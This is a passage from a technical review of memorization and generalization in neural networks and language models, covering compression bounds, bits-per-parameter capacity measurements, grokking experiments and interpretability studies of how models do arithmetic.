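| GPT-2, 124 million | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
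| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The bounds that count tokens are tighter partly because they cover less. They apply to newly drawn next tokens for passages in the training data, but not to new passages. Storing word pairs is still not enough to achieve these bounds. When Lotfi and colleagues applied the same method to tables of how often each token follows the previous one, the best guarantee was 10.5 bits.

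They also tested directly whether compression removes memorized material first. They trained one set of GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and another on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the formula-generated ones.

All these guarantees apply to the compressed models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that they may not hold for the original models. This objection matters most for the 2023 result, where compression changed the model drastically.

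In the table, larger models of the same family have weaker guarantees because they have longer descriptions while the amount of text stays the same. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose size and training text were in the proportion that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 tokens per parameter. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized them to four bits per parameter. (They left out the largest, which did not quantize properly.)

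The largest term in their bound is $C \ln V$. Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $C$ is roughly the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens:

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D} \times b \ln 2,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the number of bits per parameter. In an illustration with three bits per parameter, they put the whole gap at no more than about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For comparison, the training loss was about 2 nats, and guessing costs about 11.

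The bound became tighter as the models grew, because the loss varied less from token to token and quantization did less damage. The largest term did not shrink, because the tokens per parameter and the bits per parameter both stayed fixed. Finzi and colleagues estimated from the training curves that the information in a model grows only about as fast as the square root of its parameter count, which would make this term shrink too. But they did not base this estimate on an actual method of encoding the models.

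Qiu and colleagues supplied such a method. They train a "student" model on text that it generates itself, while a "teacher" model that learns from real text picks which of the student's samples to use. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the samples, so a description of the student only has to record the teacher's choices, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. For compute-optimal models, the description took about one bit per parameter, and less for larger models.

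When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even though the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. This complicates inferring general reasoning from small size, since a network with more parameters can have stored less. The comparison depends on when training stops. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after less text. The pattern may not hold for a large and a small model that have both trained to the end. Qiu and colleagues add that part of the larger models' advantage may come from the extra computation used to reconstruct them from their descriptions.

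### New examples and new kinds of problem

Limite's training compute corresponds to about 260 tokens per parameter, 13 times the compute-optimal ratio. If none of those tokens were repeated, the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' bound would be 13 times smaller for Limite than for a compute-optimal model quantized to the same precision. But the bound would apply only to predicting the next token in text like Limite's training data. It would not cover Limite's AIME score, because AIME problems are not random draws from that text and the score depends on whether the final answer is right.

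In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that low loss on new samples from the training distribution cannot explain the most interesting abilities of language models. They trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model beginnings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still made the numbers match, in this case by adding "bb".

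The model kept to the rule 43.7% of the time when given beginnings that never occur in the training distribution and so have no effect on the loss. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and another with examples that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept to the rule. Any guarantee based only on that loss would be the same for all three. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the tendencies of the network design and the training method.

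Their argument also works for problems that are rare instead of absent. If one question in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, a model can fail every such question and raise its average error by only 0.01 percentage points, which is far too little for any of these bounds to rule out. They prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model with this ability and a model without it can make almost identical predictions on the training distribution.

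Some evidence suggests loss is a better guide in practice than these examples imply. Across four sizes of GPT-2, Lotfi and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the loss that their theory bounds and accuracy on separate language tests. However, four models of one design are a small sample, and the tests included tasks close to ordinary text prediction, such as filling in a missing word.

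A preference for short descriptions can even favour a shortcut over a general procedure. The pupil who matches last digits needs a table of 100 products and a rule for picking the option, while the pupil who multiplies in full needs the same table plus instructions for carrying and adding. If the options for every question end in different digits, both pupils always choose correctly, but the shortcut has a shorter description and so a slightly tighter guarantee. The full procedure gains the advantage only if the training examples include enough questions on which the shortcut fails.

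## Measurements of how much a network can store

A network's parameter count sets only an upper limit on how much information it holds, since ordinary training may use only part of each parameter's capacity. Researchers have measured how much networks store by training them on data with no pattern to learn, so that a network can improve only by memorizing the data. A network's memorization capacity is the most information it can store about such data.

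### Unintended memorization

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used the link between prediction and compression to count stored bits in *How much do language models memorize?*. A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is about the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model. But a short code does not prove that the model has stored the text, because any model that has learned English can predict much of an English sentence it was not trained on.

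Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents the general regularities of the source that the data came from. They define unintended memorization as the information the trained model has about a particular text $x$ beyond what the reference supplies:

$$\text{unintended memorization} = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta).$$

Here $H(x \mid \theta)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $x$ using the reference model $\theta$, and $H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$ is the number needed using both the reference model and the trained model $\hat\theta$. In an invented example, a sentence gives a stranger's name and date of birth. Describing the sentence takes 60 bits using the reference model, which predicts the grammar, and 25 bits using both models. The difference of 35 bits is the trained model's unintended memorization of that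 sentence. The paper counts any other information the trained model has about $x$ as generalization.

With random data, no reference model is needed, because no model can predict an unseen random sequence better than chance. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* with sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode one of its training sequences in 200 bits, it must have stored 504 bits about it. As a check, they also scored 1,024 unseen random sequences and found less than 0.25 bits of apparent memorization in each.

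The experimenters then train copies of the network on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total number of stored bits rises until the network is full and then levels off, and the highest total is the network's capacity. Morris and colleagues did this with transformers of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters and found that capacity rose in proportion to the parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of the 704-bit sequences.

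Training models with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters increased the amount they stored by only 9% on average, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Ordinary training apparently leaves most of the extra bits unused.

A measurement of this kind shows how much a network stored during training, which is a lower limit on how much it could hold. When Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still improving slightly. The only certain upper limit is the number of bits used to represent each parameter. An argument that a system is too small to have stored something is therefore safest if it holds even when each parameter is assumed to store 16 or 32 bits.

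### Storing facts

Random tokens are unlike what people want a model to remember. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) instead measured capacity with facts about invented people. A program wrote short biographies giving each person's name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Excluding the name, one person's facts contain about 47.6 bits of information.

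They counted only the loss on the words that stated facts. A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" appears in many biographies, so predicting it shows no knowledge of any one person. They trained versions of GPT-2 with between one million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to ten million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The facts about a million people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits, so a model needs about 30 million parameters to learn them nearly perfectly.

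Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each model further on questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" for half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The models could give most of the stored facts as answers if the original biographies had come in varied wording. If each biography always appeared in the same words, the models could recite the facts but answered almost none of the questions. So a model that has seen an answer in several forms may be able to give it when a question is worded differently, and rewording a test question does not by itself rule out that the model is recalling a stored answer.

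### Why the figure varies

A model stores more when it sees each fact more often. With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When useful facts were mixed with seven times as much text about people who hardly ever reappeared, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 presentations and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks an encyclopedia page, reduced the loss at 100 presentations to a factor of 2.

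Architecture matters mainly when training is short. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Removing all the MLP layers lowered capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 presentations, but left it unchanged after 1,000. Tan and colleagues found a more lasting difference in adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model. After the longest training they tested, an adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the MLP layers and 2.03 on the attention layers.

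The measured capacity also depends on the task and the scoring rule. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 ones and zeros, with a few strings appearing very often and most appearing rarely. They counted a string as stored once the model predicted 90% of its digits, and found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

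| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all parameters trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, adapters of several designs | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
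| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings, most of them rare | 0.5 to 1 |

Estimates also disagree because they count different parameters. In the largest experiment in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, a transformer learned 49,920 random facts about 16,640 made-up entities, or about 700,000 bits. About 99% of its parameters were in the vocabulary table, which gave each entity its own list of 19 adjustable numbers. With the table included, the transformer stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. Leaving out the table and counting only the 4,617 parameters in the layers would give about 150 bits per parameter, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold.

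The same experiments show why the number of facts a model gets right does not directly measure how much it has stored. Some datasets had structure that made some facts derivable from others. In one, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, so half the facts followed from the other half. With careful tuning of the training process, networks could learn these datasets at a smaller size than they needed for the same number of unrelated facts. With less tuning, they needed to be as large as if the facts had been random. A network can therefore store facts it could have derived, even when deriving them would take less space.

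Doing more computation does not let a network store more in the same number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. These models used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, but their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models, counting all the parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a model passes its input through the same layers four times. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones did better on a task that required manipulating stored knowledge. The relevant size for the storage argument is therefore the total number of parameters. Extra compute per answer can raise a model's score without increasing how many answers it can store.

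### Text that exceeds the model's capacity

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they used a large model trained on the full data distribution as the reference. A weak reference would make some of the trained model's general knowledge of English look like memorization.

As the training set grew beyond the model's capacity, unintended memorization per example fell. This alone is weak evidence that the models had begun to generalize, because a fixed capacity spread over more examples leaves less for each. The loss on new text is more informative. It showed double descent, rising and then falling again as the ratio of data to model size changed. The improvement began when the training set contained more information than the model could store.

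Morris and colleagues explain this as a change in how a model can lower its training loss. While it has spare capacity, it can store details of each text. Once its capacity is full, it can improve only by finding regularities that many texts share. Random sequences share none, so a model trained on them fills up and cannot improve further. The 2025 abstract called the turning point the start of "grokking" (delayed generalization), but the 2026 version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word.

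A model past the turning point still memorizes to some extent, and it stores more about some texts than others. In these experiments, models memorized texts with rare words most heavily.

### Corpora, multiplication tables and benchmarks

The calculations below make the storage argument by applying 3.6 bits per parameter to models with billions of parameters, which are far larger than those Morris and colleagues tested. Morris and colleagues also caution that the figure may not hold for other data, architectures or training methods. However, the margins in these calculations are so large that a tenfold error would not change the conclusions.

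Take a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, an example that Morris and colleagues use. Its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes},$$

about one two-thousandth of the training text. Plain English text of that many tokens would actually take up nearer 60 terabytes, at four letters per token and a byte per letter. Seven terabytes is roughly its size after compression to one bit per letter, which makes it the fairer figure to compare with a capacity in bits. Even at 16 bits per parameter, the model could hold only 16 gigabytes, so it cannot contain its training text.

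A model could still contain any particular part of its training text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They set the threshold for a memorized passage at 0.1%. That is high for an exact match of this length, since even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy starting from its first few words. The novel has about 77,000 words, or 385,000 bits at one bit per letter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing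 it would take about 107,000 of the model's 70 billion parameters.

A billion-parameter model cannot store a multiplication table for ten-digit numbers. If numbers may start with zeros, as in Levesque's lists, there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs. Each product is below $10^{20}$ and takes up to $\log_2 10^{20} \approx 66.4$ bits to write down, so the table needs about $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ bits. The model holds $3.6 \times 10^9$ bits, which is too little by a factor of 1.8 trillion. It could store about 54 million of the products, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair is among them is about 1 in 1.8 trillion. If the model multiplies random ten-digit numbers correctly even one time in a hundred, stored products cannot explain it. The 100 products of single digits that long multiplication relies on take at most 700 bits, the capacity of fewer than 200 parameters.

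Real networks show both outcomes. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), researchers trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 300,000 multiplication problems with numbers of up to five digits. The training data included about 8,000 single-digit problems, though only 100 different ones exist, but covered less than 0.0002% of the problems with two five-digit numbers. The model did well on numbers of one or two digits and very poorly on larger ones, as one would expect if it had stored the short problems or learned rules that worked only for them. The paper also describes a 12-layer transformer that can write out the product of two 15-digit numbers directly. A table of those products would need about $10^{32}$ bits, so this network must have used regularities in multiplication.

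Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, are tiny by these standards. The widely used MMLU has about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. Storing each answer takes two bits, so the full answer key takes about 28,000 bits, the capacity of about 8,000 parameters. A working language model couldn't be that small, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens alone requires more parameters. In a billion-parameter model, the key would use less than a thousandth of one percent of the capacity.

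Storing all 14,000 questions in full would also take little room. At 100 words each, including the options, and one bit per letter, they would take up about 7 million bits, or two million parameters. The satirical paper *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (Schaeffer, 2023) announces a model called phi-CTNL, with only a million parameters, that scores 100% on several well-known benchmarks because its training data consist of those benchmarks.

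A language model of ordinary size therefore always has enough capacity to store a benchmark. Whether it has done so depends on whether its training data included the questions or close copies of them, and a few copies may be enough. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained to memorize random strings became faster at memorizing new ones. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new 100-bit strings after seeing them once. Larger models needed fewer repetitions.

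The training method also affects how much a model stores. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter shown the answers stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. In a related test, they planted random two-digit secrets in the training answers. The adapter shown the answers stored 92% of the secret bits. The one trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because it almost never produced a secret by chance and so received no reward for it.

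## Training experiments on when networks generalize

Researchers train small networks on tasks with a known rule and hold back some of the examples to see whether the networks memorize their training data or find the rule. They can vary the size of the network, the amount of data or the length of training, and see when the network starts to get the held-back examples right.

### Grokking on modular arithmetic

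Many of these experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because counting starts again after 12. When the numbers wrap around at a prime such as 97, division works too. For example, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 13 comes after 12. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all the held-back problems right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking".

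The 4,656 training answers contain about 31,000 bits. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting its vocabulary table. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the low rate measured on random labels, it could have stored the answers ten times over. It still learned a method that worked on new problems, which the storage argument gives no reason to expect.

On some operations, the network never generalized. When trained to compute $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorized the training data, even when that data covered 95% of the table.

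*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the general solution that networks find for addition, which is to place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating. On a clock, adding five hours turns the hand through five twelfths of a circle whatever the starting hour, so one operation can replace a whole table of sums.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete inside the network. One memorizes the training examples and the other follows the rule. Which one wins depends on weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large parameters. Training then minimizes

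$$\text{error on the training data} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the first term of the loss by becoming more confident in its answers, which takes larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it reaches a given level of confidence with small parameters, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit. Grokking happens if the rule-following circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

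A memorizing circuit needs larger parameter values for every example added to the training set. A circuit that follows the rule already covers the new examples, so its parameters can stay the same size. Above some critical dataset size, the rule-following circuit therefore needs smaller parameter values than the memorizing one. Because the pressure towards a rule depends on the size of the parameters rather than their number, it also acts on networks with plenty of parameters to spare.

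Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers to isolate memorization. The parameters needed for a given level of confidence grew with the dataset in these networks but stayed the same in networks that had learned to add.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they made no errors, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, even though the rule still gave the right answer to every remaining training example. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this threshold, as predicted. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 new runs settled at middling accuracy, such as 83%, apparently because neither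 circuit dominated.

The main gap in the theory is that grokking also happens without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training may have a similar built-in bias.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributed the delay instead to the size of the network's parameters at the start of training. A network can fit its training data with parameters of almost any overall size above a minimum, but it does well on new data only when that size is in a middle range. If the parameters start out very large, the network memorizes quickly and generalizes only after they have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. So the delay depends on how training is set up, and a network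 can learn a rule without the delay.

### Model size and learning speed

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested whether a network memorizes first whenever it has room to. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo each of the ten primes from 97 to 139, using half of each division table as training data. They trained each size ten times on each prime, from different random starting values.

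For each size and prime, they measured a generalization time and a memorization time, both in epochs, or passes through the training data. The generalization time is how long the network takes to get 99% of the held-back problems right. The memorization time is how long a fresh copy takes to fit 99% of an equally large dataset with random answers, where there is no rule to find.

They also estimated how large a network must be to store the training answers. For the prime 113, the 6,328 training problems have about 6.85 bits per answer, or 43,000 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 55,000 parameters.

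The results fell into three regimes. The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger networks could learn both at the same time. Even larger networks memorized the training problems first and generalized later, a pattern called grokking.

For several primes, the smallest successful networks had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to store the training answers, so they had probably found something more compact than a table. But the margin is small and the estimate is rough, and success on the held-back half of the table is much stronger evidence of this. Networks far too small to store the table were also too small to learn the rule, so only a narrow range of sizes could learn the rule without being able to store the table.

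Many networks with capacity to spare also generalized at once, contrary to the natural guess. Song and Ye explain this by the relative speed of the two processes. The memorization time depended almost entirely on $f$, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}.$$

A network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize data that would fill half of its capacity, but fewer than 40 to memorize data that would fill a tenth. Larger networks therefore memorize a given dataset faster. They also generalize faster, but generalization time falls less steeply with size than memorization time does. The two times cross at some size, above which networks memorize before they generalize.

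For the prime 113, the formulas Song and Ye fitted to their main results put the crossing at roughly 240,000 parameters, over four times the number needed to store the training answers. Consistent grokking typically began at a size about a third below the crossing. They counted a size as grokking only if all ten runs showed a delay, so at smaller sizes at least one of the ten runs generalized without a delay.

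Across the ten primes, the crossing and the start of grokking had a rank correlation of 0.988. The formulas also predicted that no size of network would consistently grok for primes above about 168, because larger tables take longer to memorize. However, Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. The pattern held when they varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the share of the table used for training. Tests with deeper networks were inconclusive.

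In these experiments, only some of the networks that could store their training data memorized it first. Most of those that did also learned the rule eventually.

### Small models that extrapolate and large ones that recall

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) make a stronger claim about size. They argue that models memorize when they are large enough to do so, and that small models learn rules because they can't memorize.

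Researchers trained four sizes of transformer to add and subtract single digits, withholding the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They trained separate copies to recite 50 sentences about capital cities, and others on both tasks together. At each test, they posed each withheld problem ten times.

| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Withheld problems, arithmetic only | Capitals recalled, capitals only | Withheld problems, both tasks |
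|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

The evidence for this striking pattern is thin because the 40 attempts cover only four problems, and Barron and White report no repeats from different random starting values. They tested every model every 250 steps and reported its best result, so a model that succeeded only at some points in training was scored the same as one that succeeded throughout. However, the pattern held when they repeated the experiment with the same weight decay for all four sizes.

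The smallest model may have been large enough to memorize the sums. The answers range from −9 to 18, so each takes less than 5 bits, and the 196 training answers take about 940 bits at most. The model's 1,460 parameters could hold about 1,150 bits at 0.785 bits per parameter, and over 5,000 at 3.6. It also did not learn to add in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and only 4.75% of subtractions. Barron and White describe its success as narrow extrapolation.

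The larger models may have failed as much because of the task as because of their size. Only 200 single-digit problems exist, and Varma and colleagues had pointed out that when there are few possible inputs, even the full table may be too small to make a rule more efficient than memorizing. This could explain why the largest model still failed after 1.5 million steps, while Power and colleagues' network, which also had spare capacity, eventually generalized from 4,656 examples.

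The experiment with both tasks is weak evidence that learning facts suppresses learning rules. The three larger models had already failed the withheld problems without any capitals to learn. The smallest model, when trained on both tasks, got only 31% of additions and 39% of subtractions right overall, so it had not even learned the problems it was trained on.

### Reasoning over chains of facts

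Some reasoning needs facts as well as rules. If A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather, but a model can work this out only if it has stored both facts. Wang, Tan and colleagues studied this in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2026) using knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts that each link two entities by a relation. They trained transformers on individual facts, then tested them on facts left out of training that followed from the others. The models had to pick the right entity from ten options without writing out any steps.

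Wang and colleagues define the best model size as the smallest size that achieves the lowest test loss. To find it, they trained models of many sizes on each graph and compared them after 10,000 steps. Smaller models did worse. Larger ones could do equally well, but their performance on new facts could decline if they were trained too long.

The best size depended on a measure of the graph's complexity, which Wang and colleagues call graph search entropy. It reflects how hard it is to predict the next step of a random walk from one entity to another:

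$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log \lambda + H^r(G)).$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of entities, $\log \lambda$ is the uncertainty about which entity comes next, and $H^r(G)$ is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of links, and it grows as the graph branches more. Suppose each of 1,000 entities has eight outgoing links, each with a different relation. A random step then involves 3 bits of uncertainty about the entity and 3 about the relation, so the graph has an entropy of 6,000 bits.

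Across the artificial graphs, the best size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of entropy. The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter is 1/124. A real graph with about 310,000 facts fell close to the same line.

The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter measures how much a graph branches, not how much a parameter in a reasoning model stores. The 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found measure the content of stored facts. Wang and colleagues point out that the two entropies measure different things, so dividing one figure by the other does not show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as storage. Some of the test scores may also come from a shortcut. The nine wrong options were random entities, so a model could have ruled many out just by knowing what kind of entity usually follows a relation.

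Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of facts in the chain instead in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Again, the model had to answer at once. With 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for chains of two facts, but chains of three needed 200,000 and chains of four needed 2 million.

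Longer chains needed more data mainly because they have more possible combinations of relations. There are $20^2 = 400$ ways to combine two relations and $20^4 = 160{,}000$ ways to combine four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned chains of four from 20,000 questions. Training on shorter chains first also reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew with chain length.

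On chains of four, GPT-2 got 6.3% of new questions right after training on 1 million questions and 100% after training on 2 million. The model was the same size both times, so size cannot explain the difference. Lack of space did not force it to generalize either, because it had enough room to memorize the training answers. Each answer was one of 100 people, so 2 million answers take about 13 million bits, and the model's 124 million parameters could hold several times that.

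The model found the people in the chain one after another as the question passed through its layers. Yao and colleagues show that the number of layers this method needs grows in proportion to the length of the chain, so two models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers can differ in how long a chain they can follow.

### Memorized errors on top of a working rule

A network can also memorize some answers while following a rule for the rest. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so the network could fit these examples only by memorizing them. They mainly analyzed the first digit of each answer.

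By step 4,000, the network gave correct answers even to the problems whose training answers were wrong. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000, so it generalized before it memorized, the reverse of the order in grokking. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then read out the network's answer after each layer. For the problems with wrong answers, an intermediate layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10%. One layer later, the network almost always gave the memorized digit. The network was still computing the sum before replacing it with the stored error.

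Du and colleagues found a closer dependence in a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When they removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal state, the network became less likely to give a wrong answer it had memorized, even though recalling that answer would not require identifying the mentor. The memorized errors relied partly on the same steps as the reasoning. A model giving a memorized answer is therefore not good evidence that it lacks a general procedure.

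### How language models do arithmetic

The networks in these experiments were small and trained for one purpose. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four general-purpose language models to see how they do arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits. Counting parameters could not have answered this question, because Llama3-8B, one of the four, has more than enough room to memorize the sums. About 500,000 additions have a total below 1,000, and storing their answers takes about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would use 1.4 million of the model's 8 billion parameters.

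They used a technique called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaces the signal from one component with the signal it produced on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changes, the component matters. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. (A neuron here is a single unit in an MLP layer.)

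Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. Several such rules together can determine an answer that no single rule could. In a simplified example, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178. Adding a rule for results below 165 leaves only 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

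Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a lookup table nor the column method children learn. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95%, because other rules still favoured the right answer. Mistakes arose because the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support, not because the models had too few rules. Problems the models got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems they got right.

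This result has two limitations. The researchers chose which patterns to look for, so they may have missed a more unified method. The models also read each number as a single token, up to a limit that varies by model (about 1,000 in Llama3-8B), and this makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number by its position on several circles and a straight line. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it encodes the last digit, and another repeats every 100. To add 37 and 48 on the first circle, a model adds seven tenths of a turn to eight tenths. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 85. The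 other circles and the line determine the rest of the answer. This method extends to ordinary addition the rotations that small networks learn for modular addition.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active for every result ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of the ten-number circle in the other. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their model of number representations worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds evidence of separate circuits for different digit positions and says there is still no unified explanation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

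Later studies examined how widely models use the same machinery. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a shared set of important neurons. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already contain the answer, though, so this is better evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation than that they share all of it.

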